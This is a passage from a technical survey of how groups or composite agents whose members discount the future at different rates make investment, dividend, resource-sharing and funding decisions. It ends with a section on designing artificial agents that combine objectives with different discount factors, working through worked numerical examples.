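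There isn't always a best equilibrium. Deng and colleagues let the planner apply a function φ to each member's expected payoff before adding up the results. The more sharply φ curves downwards, the more the planner favours the impatient members, whose discounted payoffs are lower. With a φ that doesn't count any payoff above some cap, they find cases where the best equilibrium is not the one in which the group waits most often. In other cases, no equilibrium is best everywhere, because one rule is better at some values of the asset and another is better at others. The group then has no obvious way to choose between them.

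### Adding capacity that cannot be sold

*Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* (Wei and Wei, 2024) studies a decision closer to the conflict between investing and consuming. A firm can add units of capacity at a fixed cost each, but can never sell them. It pays now and later receives revenue that fluctuates with demand. Wei and Wei find that, for a given initial discount rate, the firm invests earlier if its impatience declines faster with delay. This seems to contradict Ebert and colleagues.

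Suppose a unit costs 100 and the revenue it brings has a volatility of 20% and no trend. Their formula gives the revenue per period at which each decision maker buys another unit:

| Who decides | Buys a unit when it would bring in |
|---|---|
| Patient subagent alone | 9.5 |
| Both, equally weighted | 16.9 |
| One agent with the mean rate | 20.1 |
| Impatient subagent alone | 30.1 |

Here the patient subagent acts first, and the mixed group's choice again moves from the mean-rate agent's towards the patient agent's. Wei and Wei reconcile the two results through risk, because waiting for a higher project value is a gamble in one model and paying a fixed cost for uncertain revenue is a gamble in the other. Patience is a simpler explanation that also works when there is no risk. For example, the project in the opening section costs 1 now and pays off for certain after ten periods. The composite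 agent would accept it if it paid 2.83, whereas an agent with the mean rate would require 3.94.

Whether the mixed group buys late depends on the benchmark. Wei and Wei point out that earlier work compared present-biased investors with an agent that uses their long-run rate. In the running example, that is the patient subagent's rate, and compared with an agent using it, the mixed group buys late, at 16.9 instead of 9.5. Wei and Wei argue for using the initial rate, which is the mean in this example, because declining impatience has not yet affected it.

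Smooth pasting can also give a threshold that is not an equilibrium. Wei and Wei prove that this happens when two discount rates are far enough apart. In the example, it happens if the impatient subagent's discount factor is below about 0.69. If that factor is 0.5, the mean rate is 37.2% and the formula gives a threshold of 27.9. At that threshold, delaying the purchase loses revenue of 27.9 a period but saves the group 37.2 a period on the cost of 100, so the group would rather wait. But if it expected to wait until revenue reached 37.2, then at a revenue of 30 it would value owning the unit at 124 and would buy immediately. Each self therefore wants to leave the purchase to its successor only if the successor will make it soon.

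Wei's thesis shows that, for a stopping problem with the same threshold formula, the equilibrium equations then have no suitably smooth solution of any kind. The theory does not predict when such a group will act. A researcher who relied on smooth pasting would still get a plausible number, which is why Wei and Wei insist on checking it.

### Dividends

Paying dividends is like consuming, and keeping the money in the firm is like saving. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* models a firm whose cash reserve rises and falls at random. A planner acting for shareholders with different discount rates decides when to pay dividends, and the firm closes if the reserve reaches zero. In the simplest equilibria, the firm pays out any cash above some barrier and keeps the rest.

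If the planner adds up the shareholders' discounted dividends with fixed weights, there is exactly one such barrier. For a firm that earns 10 a period on average with a standard deviation of 20, the running example gives:

| Who decides | Barrier | Average life of the firm, starting at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Patient subagent alone | 83 | 115 periods |
| Both, equally weighted | 55 | 24 periods |
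| One agent with the mean rate | 47 | 14 periods |
| Impatient subagent alone | 33 | 5 periods |

The planner can also apply a concave φ to each shareholder's expected discounted dividends before adding them, as Deng and colleagues do. They call this ambiguity aversion, a term from the theory of choice under unknown probabilities, but here it means aversion to disagreement about the discount rate. All shareholders receive the same dividends, so those with high discount rates always value the dividends least, and a concave φ gives these shareholders extra weight. In the paper's numerical examples, the barrier rises with the proportion of patient shareholders and falls as the planner becomes more averse. In the example above, an exponential φ that reduces the patient subagent's weight at the barrier from 50% to 35% lowers the barrier from 55 to 47, which cancels the effect of diversity.

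The form of φ matters as much as its strength. With an exponential φ, paying every shareholder the same lump sum reduces all their weights in the same proportion, so the planner still wants the same barrier afterwards. With a logarithmic φ, a lump sum brings the shareholders' totals proportionally closer together, so the impatient ones lose their extra weight. After a large payment, the planner would prefer to have kept more in the firm. The best barrier therefore depends on how much the firm has just paid out, and the paper proves that no single barrier is an equilibrium under logarithmic or power functions.

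In *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) add business conditions that switch between two states, each with its own dividend barrier. They prove that an equilibrium with such barriers exists for two groups of shareholders with different discount rates. In their simulations, spreading the two rates further apart around the same mean raises both barriers. A firm may also pay a sudden dividend without new earnings when conditions switch to the state with the lower barrier.

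### Fixed weights and buyouts

The weights are inputs to all these models. Wei says that the thesis does not model the negotiation or voting that might produce them, and makes no moral argument about what they should be. The weights also stay the same at every date. If they followed the updating rule instead, the group's threshold for the real option would rise over time towards the patient subagent's 215.

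A more serious omission is that the members cannot make deals with one another. Suppose the project is worth 158 and the two subagents are about to invest and split the profit, taking 28.8 each. The patient subagent, if it were alone, would wait until the project was worth 215, and it values the whole project at 64.3 if it can do so. If it had the cash, it could therefore buy the impatient subagent's half for anything between 28.8 and 35.5, and both would gain. It would then control the project alone and wait for 215. Shareholders make such trades whenever they sell shares. If the impatient shareholders in the example sold out to the patient ones, the barrier would rise from 55 to 83.

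## Strategic models: shared resources, bargaining and public goods

When two countries fish the same sea, each fleet can catch the fish that the other leaves in the water. No planner weighs the countries' interests, and neither country has a separate stock of its own. Subagents that share one stock are in the same position, so when a patient subagent saves, the others can consume some of what it saved.

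### Open access

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same population, each taking into account what the other will do. International disputes over fishing rights motivated the model. It allows the countries to have different discount factors as long as they don't cooperate (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025, *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*).

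In the running example, both subagents decide at the same time how much of the stock to take and consume. Economists usually look for an equilibrium in which each subagent takes a fixed share of the stock and neither would gain by changing its own share.

Suppose the impatient subagent takes a share h₂ every period. The patient one then has (1 − h₂)S to divide between its own consumption c and next period's stock. Later periods still have a total weight of 19 for it, so it maximises

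$$\ln c+19\,\ln\big((1-h_2)S-c\big)$$

and the best choice is one twentieth of what the other leaves. The impatient subagent takes one fifth of what the patient one leaves, by the same reasoning:

$$h_1=(1-\beta_1)(1-h_2),\qquad h_2=(1-\beta_2)(1-h_1)$$

In the solution, the patient subagent takes 4.0% of the stock each period and the impatient one takes 19.2%. The remaining 76.8% grows to 84.4% of the original stock, so the stock shrinks by 15.6% a period. With the impatient subagent alone, it would shrink by only 12%. Adding the patient subagent makes the stock shrink faster because it takes 4.0% and the impatient one cuts its own share by less than one percentage point in response.

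The patient subagent has little reason to hold back further. A unit that it leaves in the stock grows to 1.1 by the next period, but the impatient subagent then takes 0.21 of those 1.1 units, so the patient subagent's own return on saving is −11%. If its discount factor rose from 0.95 to 0.99, it would consume less, only 0.8% of the stock each period, and the stock would still shrink by almost 13% a period. With the original discount factors, its share of total consumption stays at 17% in every period.

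Subagents can overuse a shared resource even when they are equally patient. The formula that Alderborn and Marín-Solano derive for identical players implies that two subagents with β = 0.95 would together take 9.5% of the stock and let it shrink slowly, although either alone would let it grow by 4.5% a period. Five of them would take 21%, more than the impatient subagent takes on its own.

Real fish populations grow more slowly as they approach the maximum the sea can support. In the fish war, if x is the population left after fishing, as a fraction of that maximum, the next population is x^α, with α between 0 and 1. The stock then settles at a positive level. Discount factors affect the outcome only through their product with α, so a difference in patience has less effect on a stock that renews itself quickly. At α = 0.5, the patient subagent takes 31% of the stock each period and the impatient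 one takes 42%, and the stock settles at 28% of its maximum. If the impatient subagent fished alone, the stock would settle at 40%.

We can measure the damage in the running example by finding the smallest private account each subagent would accept for giving up open access to the stock of 100. The impatient subagent would need 81.4 and the patient one 1.4. The patient subagent's figure is so low because its consumption under open access keeps falling, and with logarithmic utility each halving of consumption lowers utility by the same amount, however little is left. The two figures add up to 82.8, so open access wastes about a sixth of the stock's value.

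### One bargain or many

Both subagents would therefore gain from a division that gives the patient subagent more than 1.4 and the impatient subagent more than 81.4. Equal weights lead to an 80/20 division, which would leave the impatient subagent worse off because it would get only 20. Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* raises this objection to *A great fish war model with asymmetric players* (Breton and Keoula, 2014), which uses weighted sums for countries with different discount rates. Maximising such a sum can leave a country worse off than it would be without cooperation.

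Rettieva proposes using the Nash bargaining solution instead. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. If the patient subagent receives an account of a, the product is

$$20\,\ln\frac{a}{1.4}\;\times\;5\,\ln\frac{100-a}{81.4}$$

where 20 and 5 are the total weights that the subagents put on all periods. The product is largest when the patient subagent gets 7.3 and the impatient one 92.7. This is the efficient plan with a Pareto weight of only 2% on the patient subagent. It has a weak bargaining position because it has far more to lose from open access. Even so, the deal is as good for it as multiplying its open-access consumption by five on every date, compared with a 14% increase for the impatient one.

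If the deal is binding, the patient subagent still ends up with almost everything. Its account overtakes the other subagent's on date 15. The total stock falls until date 21 and then grows.

The outcome changes if the subagents bargain again every period. Gerhard Sorger proposed a model of this kind in 2006, called recursive Nash bargaining. If the parties fail to agree, they return to open access for one period and then resume talks. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of the stock that the subagents agree to consume, and let r be the share they leave. Future bargains will follow the same rule whatever happens today, so today's agreement matters only for current consumption and the size of the stock. In the running example, the subagents maximise

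$$\left[\ln\frac{s_1}{0.040}+19\,\ln\frac{r}{0.768}\right]\left[\ln\frac{s_2}{0.192}+4\,\ln\frac{r}{0.768}\right]$$

The two subagents agree that the patient one will consume 1.4% of the stock and the impatient one 14.2%. The patient subagent accepts less than it would take under open access to get the impatient one to leave more of the stock.

| Starting from a stock of 100 | Open access | New bargain every period | One binding bargain |
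|---|---|---|---|
| Patient subagent's consumption on date 0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Impatient subagent's consumption on date 0 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Stock after ten periods | 18 | 47 | 37 |
| Stock after thirty periods | 0.6 | 10.5 | 29 |
| Equivalent private account, patient | 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Equivalent private account, impatient | 81.4 | 87.8 | 92.7 |

Under repeated bargaining, the subagents face the same threat each time, so they always reach the same terms. Together they behave like a composite agent that replans every period with a fixed weight of 9% on the patient subagent. The stock shrinks by 7.2% a period forever, and the patient subagent never gains influence. At date 0, both subagents would prefer the single bargain, which lets the impatient one consume more early on in exchange for giving up most consumption in the distant future.

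*A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (2021) extends Sorger's approach to continuous time, where a breakdown in talks lasts only a moment. Although so short a breakdown does little harm, the threat of it still affects the terms, because the benefit of agreeing for that moment is equally small. In the running example, the patient subagent's weight is between 9% and 10% in both versions.

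### Paying the impatient first

The single bargain does better because it trades consumption across time. Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner studied such trades in 1999 for repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices every period. Players with different discount factors can get average payoffs beyond the range they could reach by mixing the outcomes of a single period, which equally patient players cannot do.

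Suppose the two subagents have one unit of utility to divide each period and cannot store it. If they divide it in fixed proportions, their shares add up to 100%. If the impatient subagent instead gets everything for the first five periods and the patient one gets everything afterwards, the arrangement is worth as much to the impatient subagent as a permanent 67% share, and as much to the patient one as a permanent 77% share. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences* (Houba and Wen, 2006) shows that standard results about negotiation can fail when such arrangements are possible. Earlier work had assumed that the parties could never expect more than the best contracts with constant terms would give them.

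This trade needs enforcement after date 5, when the impatient subagent has already had its share. If either subagent can secure 0.2 units a period by refusing to cooperate, the impatient one will refuse from date 5 onwards. Making both subagents more patient doesn't solve this, because the plan gives the impatient one nothing more that it could lose by refusing. Lehrer and Pauzner found that some trades that benefit both players cannot be equilibria, however patient the players are.

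The subagents can still agree to a smaller trade. If the impatient one gets everything for five periods and 0.2 in each later period, it has no reason to leave. The arrangement is worth 74% to the impatient subagent and 62% to the patient one, so it preserves most of the benefit.

The bargain over the growing stock has the same weakness. Suppose either subagent can cancel the agreement at the start of any period, permanently returning the whole stock to open access. The impatient subagent prefers open access once its account falls below 81.4% of the total, which happens on date 7. A patient subagent that foresaw this would not agree to the original terms.

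The two subagents could agree to terms that neither would ever want to cancel, but those terms would limit how far the patient subagent's influence could grow. Its weight could rise to about 13%, at which point the impatient subagent would be indifferent between keeping the agreement and leaving it. From then on, the impatient subagent would receive 87% of consumption and the stock would shrink by 5.7% a period.

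Even this relies on a threat to stay in open access after a breakdown, which the subagents might not carry out because both would gain by negotiating again. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) looks for equilibria in the fish war that survive such renegotiation. If the impatient subagent expected a breakdown to lead to new bargains every period, it would abandon the single bargain on date 4 instead of date 7.

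Bataille and Zou (2024), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, find a similar pattern in a model of two countries that manage a fish stock together. The countries agree on a common discount rate that lies between their individual rates, and they divide the benefits in fixed proportions. Either country can leave at any time, and the two then compete. Whatever the proportions, the agreement breaks down within a finite time. Bataille and Zou assume that the countries at first expect it to last forever, so the model doesn't show what agreement they would sign if they foresaw the breakdown.

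Bataille and Zou's motivating case is Norway's withdrawal in 2002 from an arrangement for managing herring in the north-east Atlantic. The countries had set quotas when stocks were low, and the fish had since changed their migration routes. The case shows how fixed shares can become unacceptable, but it isn't direct evidence about patience. Bataille and Zou's remedy keeps both countries in the agreement by recalculating the shares as circumstances change. It uses the Shapley value, a formula that gives each member a share based on what it contributes to the group.

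### Separate budgets for a shared good

Subagents may have separate budgets and still care about the same thing, as when two foundations fund the same cause. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders with different discount rates who care only about total spending on a public good. Each decides when to spend its own budget, and unspent money earns a return. Both funders benefit when either one spends, but neither can spend the other's savings.

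In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. A funder that spends at two different times must be indifferent about moving a little money from one time to the other, or it would move some. Two funders with different discount rates cannot both be indifferent, so they don't share the cost over any stretch of time, however small the difference in their rates. Funders with the same discount rate could divide the cost in any way.

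Suppose each funder has a budget of 50, and their discount rates are the running example's 5.1% and 22.3%, in continuous time. If both had to commit to their spending schedules at the outset, the impatient funder would pay for the first 7.5 periods, and total spending would not jump when the patient one took over. If they can instead respond to each other as they go, the impatient funder runs out of money after only 4.9 periods. It can spend faster because it knows the patient funder will start sooner rather than leave the good unfunded.

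The size of this effect follows from the impatient funder's choice of when to stop. Let x be the rate of spending just before the handover and y the rate just after. Paying for a moment longer has a benefit of ln x − ln y, the difference in utility during that moment. The patient funder also saves money, which raises its spending at every later date by 5.1% per period of delay. The impatient funder values this at 0.051/0.223, or 0.23. The cost is x units of money, each worth 1/x, or 1 in total. At the best stopping time, these balance:

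$$\ln\frac{x}{y}+0.23=1$$

so y is 46% of x. In the example, spending drops from 8.9 to 4.1 a period at the handover. Compared with the case where both commit at the outset, this first-mover advantage is worth as much to the impatient funder as a 5% increase in total spending at every date. The patient one loses the equivalent of 8%.

Trammell proves that any feasible outcome both funders prefer to the one just described can also be an equilibrium, if they return to the original pattern after any breach. The funders can therefore keep to an efficient plan without outside enforcement, provided that each sees the other's spending immediately. The patient funder is more tempted to cheat, by holding back its contribution and keeping the money for later. With a shared stock, the temptation is stronger for the impatient subagent, which can spend its share and then take more.

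In the basic equilibrium, the patient funder always invests everything until the impatient funder has run out of money. If the impatient funder cannot borrow, or ignores what the patient one will contribute later, the patient funder invests everything only under a stricter condition. For example, if the impatient funder always spends 22.3% of its remaining budget per period, the patient funder waits only while that amount is more than it would choose to spend from both budgets combined. It therefore starts by investing everything if it has less than 77% of the total money. With equal budgets, it waits 5.4 periods and then adds just enough to keep total spending at the level it would choose if it owned both budgets.

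Waiting is especially valuable to a small patient funder, because a small contribution adds little while the impatient funder is spending heavily but can do much more once that funder's money has gone. Suppose a rule makes the patient funder spend at least 5.1% of its budget per period from the start, the rate it would choose if it were the only funder. The impatient funder again spends 22.3% of its own budget. To escape the rule, the patient funder would give up 19% of its budget if it had half the money, 76% if it had 1% and 88% if it had 0.1%. Trammell proves that this figure approaches 100% as the patient funder's share of the money approaches zero.

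Trammell applies the result to laws that require charitable foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets, such as the 5% minimum in the United States. The practical case for waiting is weaker than these figures suggest, because the model has only two funders, who earn certain returns and fully know each other's preferences. If new impatient funders kept arriving, the public good would never become as underfunded as the patient funder expects.

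The argument for waiting still works when spending has lasting effects. Even though a school built now brings benefits for decades, the more patient funder may prefer to wait if investing the money would pay for two schools in twenty years. Trammell shows that the split between early and late funders persists under fairly general conditions of this kind, at least when the funders choose their spending schedules at the same time.

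Trammell's funders cannot keep the money for themselves, but where people can choose how much to contribute, patient members may end up making up for what the others don't contribute. Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, study a project that delivers its benefit only when complete. They find that adding patient members gives the impatient ones a stronger incentive to rely on others' contributions. If the difference in patience is large enough, impatient members respond to higher contributions from others by contributing less, while patient members respond by contributing more.

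### Which rules favour the patient subagent

The patient subagent prevails when it can protect its savings from the impatient subagent until that subagent has spent its own share. Under a binding bargain, the patient subagent eventually gets almost all of the stock. If the two fund a shared good from separate budgets, it controls spending once the impatient subagent's budget runs out. It doesn't need a large starting share in either case. Even if it started with an account of 1.4 out of 100, the least it would accept in place of open access, its account would overtake the impatient subagent's by date 25.

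The impatient subagent gets most of the consumption when it can take from the common stock or demand new terms after it has spent its share. Under open access it gets 83% of consumption on every date, and under repeated bargaining it gets 91%, although the stock lasts longer than under open access. Moving from open access to secure accounts would benefit both subagents, but the impatient one would accept only if it started with more than four-fifths of the stock.

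## Artificial agents built from objectives with different discount factors

The designer of an artificial agent can settle some of these conflicts in advance. When a single agent serves several objectives, no objective can act separately to draw on the stock or break an agreement. The designer chooses how to weight the objectives and what the agent remembers, and the choice about memory matters a great deal.

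Researchers usually describe such an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state, and the agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. If there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are Markovian and there is one constant discount factor, then some memoryless strategy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, is optimal.

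### Work and play

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example with only one state, where the agent either works or plays at every step. Playing earns 0.5 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 under an objective with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its values under the two objectives.

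| Plan | Value on date 0 |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

On date 0, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the agent plays. Seen from date 0, playing on date 1 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work from then on. But if it recalculates the values on each date, they are always 0.5 and 0.3, so it keeps putting off work and plays forever.

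This agent loses more than two-thirds of the value it could have had because it replans. In the running example, each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, so a replanning agent compromises and consumes 8% of the stock. Here the value of playing never diminishes, so the agent devotes the whole step to whichever objective offers more at the moment.

An agent with a memoryless strategy could work forever and get 3.00. It can't get 3.20, because that requires playing on date 0 and working on date 1, and the state is the same on both dates.

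### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no way of combining objectives can meet all of these conditions:

- The composite agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, under which an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- It is time-consistent, or in Pitis's term "dynamically consistent".
- It satisfies Pareto indifference, so if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the composite agent is too.
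- The method works for any objectives that satisfy the first two conditions themselves, whatever their discount factors, and every objective can affect the result.

Pareto indifference is weaker than the Pareto condition used so far. Pitis chose it so that the composite agent could count an objective negatively, such as one held by a sociopath.

The proof values the same choice in two ways. By a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, the axioms on gambles and Pareto indifference force the composite agent to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with weights w₁ and w₂. Take two prospects that share their first action and differ afterwards. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in their value to each objective, measured from the next step. The reward for the first action cancels, so today the prospects differ by w₁β₁d₁ + w₂β₂d₂. But time consistency gives the composite agent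 a discount factor of its own, β_C, which it applies to the difference it will see at the next step. The two results must agree:

$$w_1\beta_1 d_1+w_2\beta_2 d_2=\beta_C\,(w_1 d_1+w_2 d_2)$$

This has to hold for every such pair of prospects. If the two prospects have equal value under objective 1 but not under objective 2, then d₁ = 0 and β_C must equal β₂. If they have equal value only under objective 2, β_C must equal β₁. Pitis constructs both kinds of pair by randomising between strategies in the right proportions. The objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, although the fourth condition allowed them to differ.

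For the agent that works and plays, working on date 1 instead of playing is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 when measured from date 1, but 0.27 − 0.25 = +0.02 when measured from date 0. A single positive discount factor could not cause this change of sign.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem allowed a dictatorial rule, but the requirement here that every objective be able to affect the result excludes one. Pitis instead drops an assumption that isn't on the list, that the composite agent's preferences don't depend on its history. This assumption has the same role as time invariance in the earlier theorems.

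### One remembered number per objective

If the weights can depend on history, the updating rule that Millner and Heal derived removes the time inconsistency. Under this rule, equal weights of 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work after one step. Another step of play is then worth 0.25 and a step of work 0.27, so the agent works, as it planned.

The agent can store one number for each objective instead of its whole history. It starts each number at 1 and multiplies it by β_i/β_C at every step. If the state includes these numbers, the combined reward is Markovian again and standard methods apply. When the discount factors are constant, the numbers depend only on how much time has passed, so tracking the time would be enough. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and action, in which case the agent needs the numbers themselves.

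The theorem leaves β_C undetermined. Pitis mentions setting it to the highest individual factor, here 0.9, or choosing it at each step so that the weights always add up to one. With equal starting weights, the second method gives 0.7 at the first step and approaches 0.9 over time. The choice doesn't affect what the agent does from a given position, because only the ratio of the weights matters and β_C cancels out of it. It would matter if the agent had to compare positions with different histories. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

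### Letting old weights fade

A perfectly consistent agent acts forever on the preferences it had on date 0. Pitis objects that preferences change, and that people today shouldn't have to carry out the wishes of their ancestors.

Giving every later date some weight in a single objective doesn't help much. The weights must add up to a finite total, so if utilities are bounded, some finite number of early dates can outweigh all the others combined. If all dates are treated equally instead, the best memoryless strategy is to work forever, even though playing once on date 0 would raise the value on that date from 3.00 to 3.20 without lowering the value on any later date.

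Pitis's compromise, called historical discounting, lets old weights fade. At each step the agent updates its number y_i for each objective and then moves it part of the way back to the objective's original weight w_i:

$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;\eta\,\frac{\beta_i}{\beta_C}\,y_i+(1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Setting η = 1 gives the updating rule, and setting η = 0 makes the agent start over at every step. If the preferences themselves change, w_i is the objective's weight under the current preferences.

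To test the compromise, Pitis lets the agent's preferences drift from constant play to occasional play over the first ten steps. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value on date 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
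| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the agent keeps 97% of the value available on date 0 and still acts on its new preferences from date 15, whereas at η = 1 it never acts on them.

A simpler alternative is to reset the numbers every N steps. If preferences didn't drift, an agent that did this would play once after each reset, whereas one with a high enough η would play only on date 0. Resetting every ten steps is worth 3.04 on date 0, which is only slightly better than working forever.

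Fading also stops the patient subagent from taking over. In the running example, with η = 0.9 and β_C = 0.95, the patient subagent's weight levels off at 71% instead of approaching 100%. The composite agent eventually consumes 6.4% of the stock each period, and the stock grows by 3.0% a period. The stock grows by 1.2% a period under replanning and by 4.5% in the long run under the updating rule.

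But β_C no longer cancels, because the agent adds a fixed amount to each number, which makes the numbers' absolute size matter. In the running example, setting β_C to 1 lowers the patient subagent's long-run weight to 66%. The choice of β_C can also reverse what an agent does. With η = 0.65 and no drift in preferences, the agent that works and plays would stop playing after three steps if β_C were 0.9 but play forever if it were 1. A designer who wants fading weights therefore has to answer the question that Pitis leaves open.

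*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists a related problem among the open challenges for systems that serve many agents. A society might want the system to discount the past if it thinks that who received a resource ten years ago should not affect who gets it now. Millner and Heal's example of the twins Ada and Bertha suggests the opposite, because a planner who forgot how much each had already spent would be unfair to Bertha.

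### How much memory the best strategy needs

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, the two principals with discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3, Alice and Bob, run a hotel together. Each earns $3 million a year. They can expand the hotel in any year, in which case each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. The agent acting for them maximises the sum of their discounted earnings:

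| Years before expanding | Alice ($ million) | Bob ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years. An agent that replanned every year with equal weights would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand. A memoryless agent that doesn't randomise must expand at once or never, and never is better. If it can randomise, it does best by expanding with a probability of about one in five each year, for a total of 13.68. (Readers who check these figures will find that the paper gives the best total as 14.2. Its 13.67 for a random strategy requires a 3/4 probability of waiting each year, not the 1/4 it states.)

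The reason for the switch after two years also explains the general result. If the expansion is delayed by one year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, valued in the year of the decision. Valued from the start, Alice's loss is multiplied by 2/3 for each year that has passed, and Bob's gain by 1/3. The net benefit of another year's delay is therefore 1.00 at the start, 0.11 after one year and −0.11 after two, and it stays negative afterwards.

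With any number of principals, departing from the most patient one's favourite strategy eventually hurts that principal more than it benefits all the others combined. The agent can therefore achieve the best total by counting steps for a finite time and then following the most patient principal's strategy forever, using the others' preferences only to break ties. The less patient principals otherwise influence only the early steps.

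The paper turns this into an algorithm. It finds the long-run strategy first, calculates the gain from departing from it at each step until no departure can help, and then solves that finite problem backwards from its last step. If the impatient principal's possible gain is at first G times the patient one's loss, the number of steps to consider is about

$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln(\beta_1/\beta_2)}$$

For G = 100, that is 27 periods with the running example's discount factors, but almost 4,400 with factors of 0.95 and 0.949. The algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as the discount factors are "reasonably spaced". Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The factors are reasonably spaced if 1/(β₁/β₂ − 1) is no larger than a polynomial in the problem's size for each pair of neighbouring factors. In the running example, this expression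 equals 5.3.

Restricting the agent to memoryless strategies makes the calculation harder as well as the outcome worse. Deciding whether any memoryless strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, even for two principals who receive the same rewards, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The paper proves this with discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4 and a choice between losing 1 now to gain 1 at every later step and the reverse. The agent should make the investment if it reaches the choice after three steps but not after two, and a memoryless agent has to choose the same way in both cases. The paper links many such choices so that getting them all right would solve a logic problem known to be NP-hard.

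Much of the structure was known before the 2026 paper, whose main contribution is to work out how hard the best strategies are to compute. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz (1994), shows that memoryless strategies can be suboptimal even if they randomise. With finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal strategy that depends only on the state and the date, and stops changing with the date after a finite time. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz add that including a clock in the state turns the problem into a standard one with a single discount factor.

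### Choosing a consistent objective for an inconsistent person

A designer may also face a person whose own motives have different discount factors, and have to decide which consistent objective an artificial agent should pursue for them. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, gives the person a long-term reward L and a short-term reward S. On turn t, the person maximises

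$$R_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\left(\beta_L^{\tau}L_{t+\tau}+\beta_S^{\tau}S_{t+\tau}\right),\qquad 0<\beta_S<\beta_L\le 1$$

The person recalculates this sum every turn. They plan mostly for the long-term reward, but abandon the plan when a short-term pleasure becomes available.

One solution is to freeze today's objective, which amounts to the updating rule. Armstrong objects that this almost destroys one of the person's sources of reward. With the discount factors for work and play, play's weight relative to work falls to 0.3% after ten steps.

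In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy replies that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing a successor will give the highest rating to one that shares its current utility function. But the same argument applies on every date. On date 5 it supports freezing the date-5 objective, which gives a different successor, so it doesn't determine which date's objective the designer should freeze.

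Armstrong also considers giving both rewards the same discount factor, which makes the short-term reward far more important in long-term plans. If work and play both had a discount factor of 0.9, playing forever would be worth 5 and working forever 3. The agent would be consistent and would play forever, just as the replanning agent does. Pitis suggests that the impossibility would disappear if there were an objectively correct discount factor for every objective. Armstrong's example suggests that the designer would also have to reconsider the size of the rewards.

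Armstrong's remaining proposal starts from how people see their own short-term pleasures, which they may regard as quirks to keep or as indulgences to reduce slightly. The designer would then look for a consistent reward that produces roughly the same mix of long-term and short-term rewards in typical circumstances, but more efficiently. Pitis's reward for occasional play would suit someone who sees play as an indulgence. But this approach assumes that the person's present behaviour is worth preserving, so it would give a procrastinator who always plays an agent that does the same.

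### Tests in trained agents

Pitis's results and the findings on memory and computation are theorems, illustrated with small examples. The 2026 paper also times its algorithm on randomly generated problems with up to 101 principals, but this tests only speed. Armstrong's analysis is informal. None of these works trains an agent. The experiments that do cover a narrower case, in which one reward has several discount factors.

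In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each action under many discount factors at once. Their agent combined the estimates using fixed weights to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Because it used the same weights at every step, it was in effect constantly replanning.

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) applied the updating rule instead. They trained both versions on 50 Atari video games, with three runs per game. The version that updated its weights did better in 39 of the games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It still did considerably better than a version that had access to the time but used the inconsistent objective, so access to the time doesn't explain the result.

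Greater patience might explain part of it, though. Updating shifts weight towards the highest discount factors as a game goes on, and points in an Atari game count equally no matter when the player wins them.

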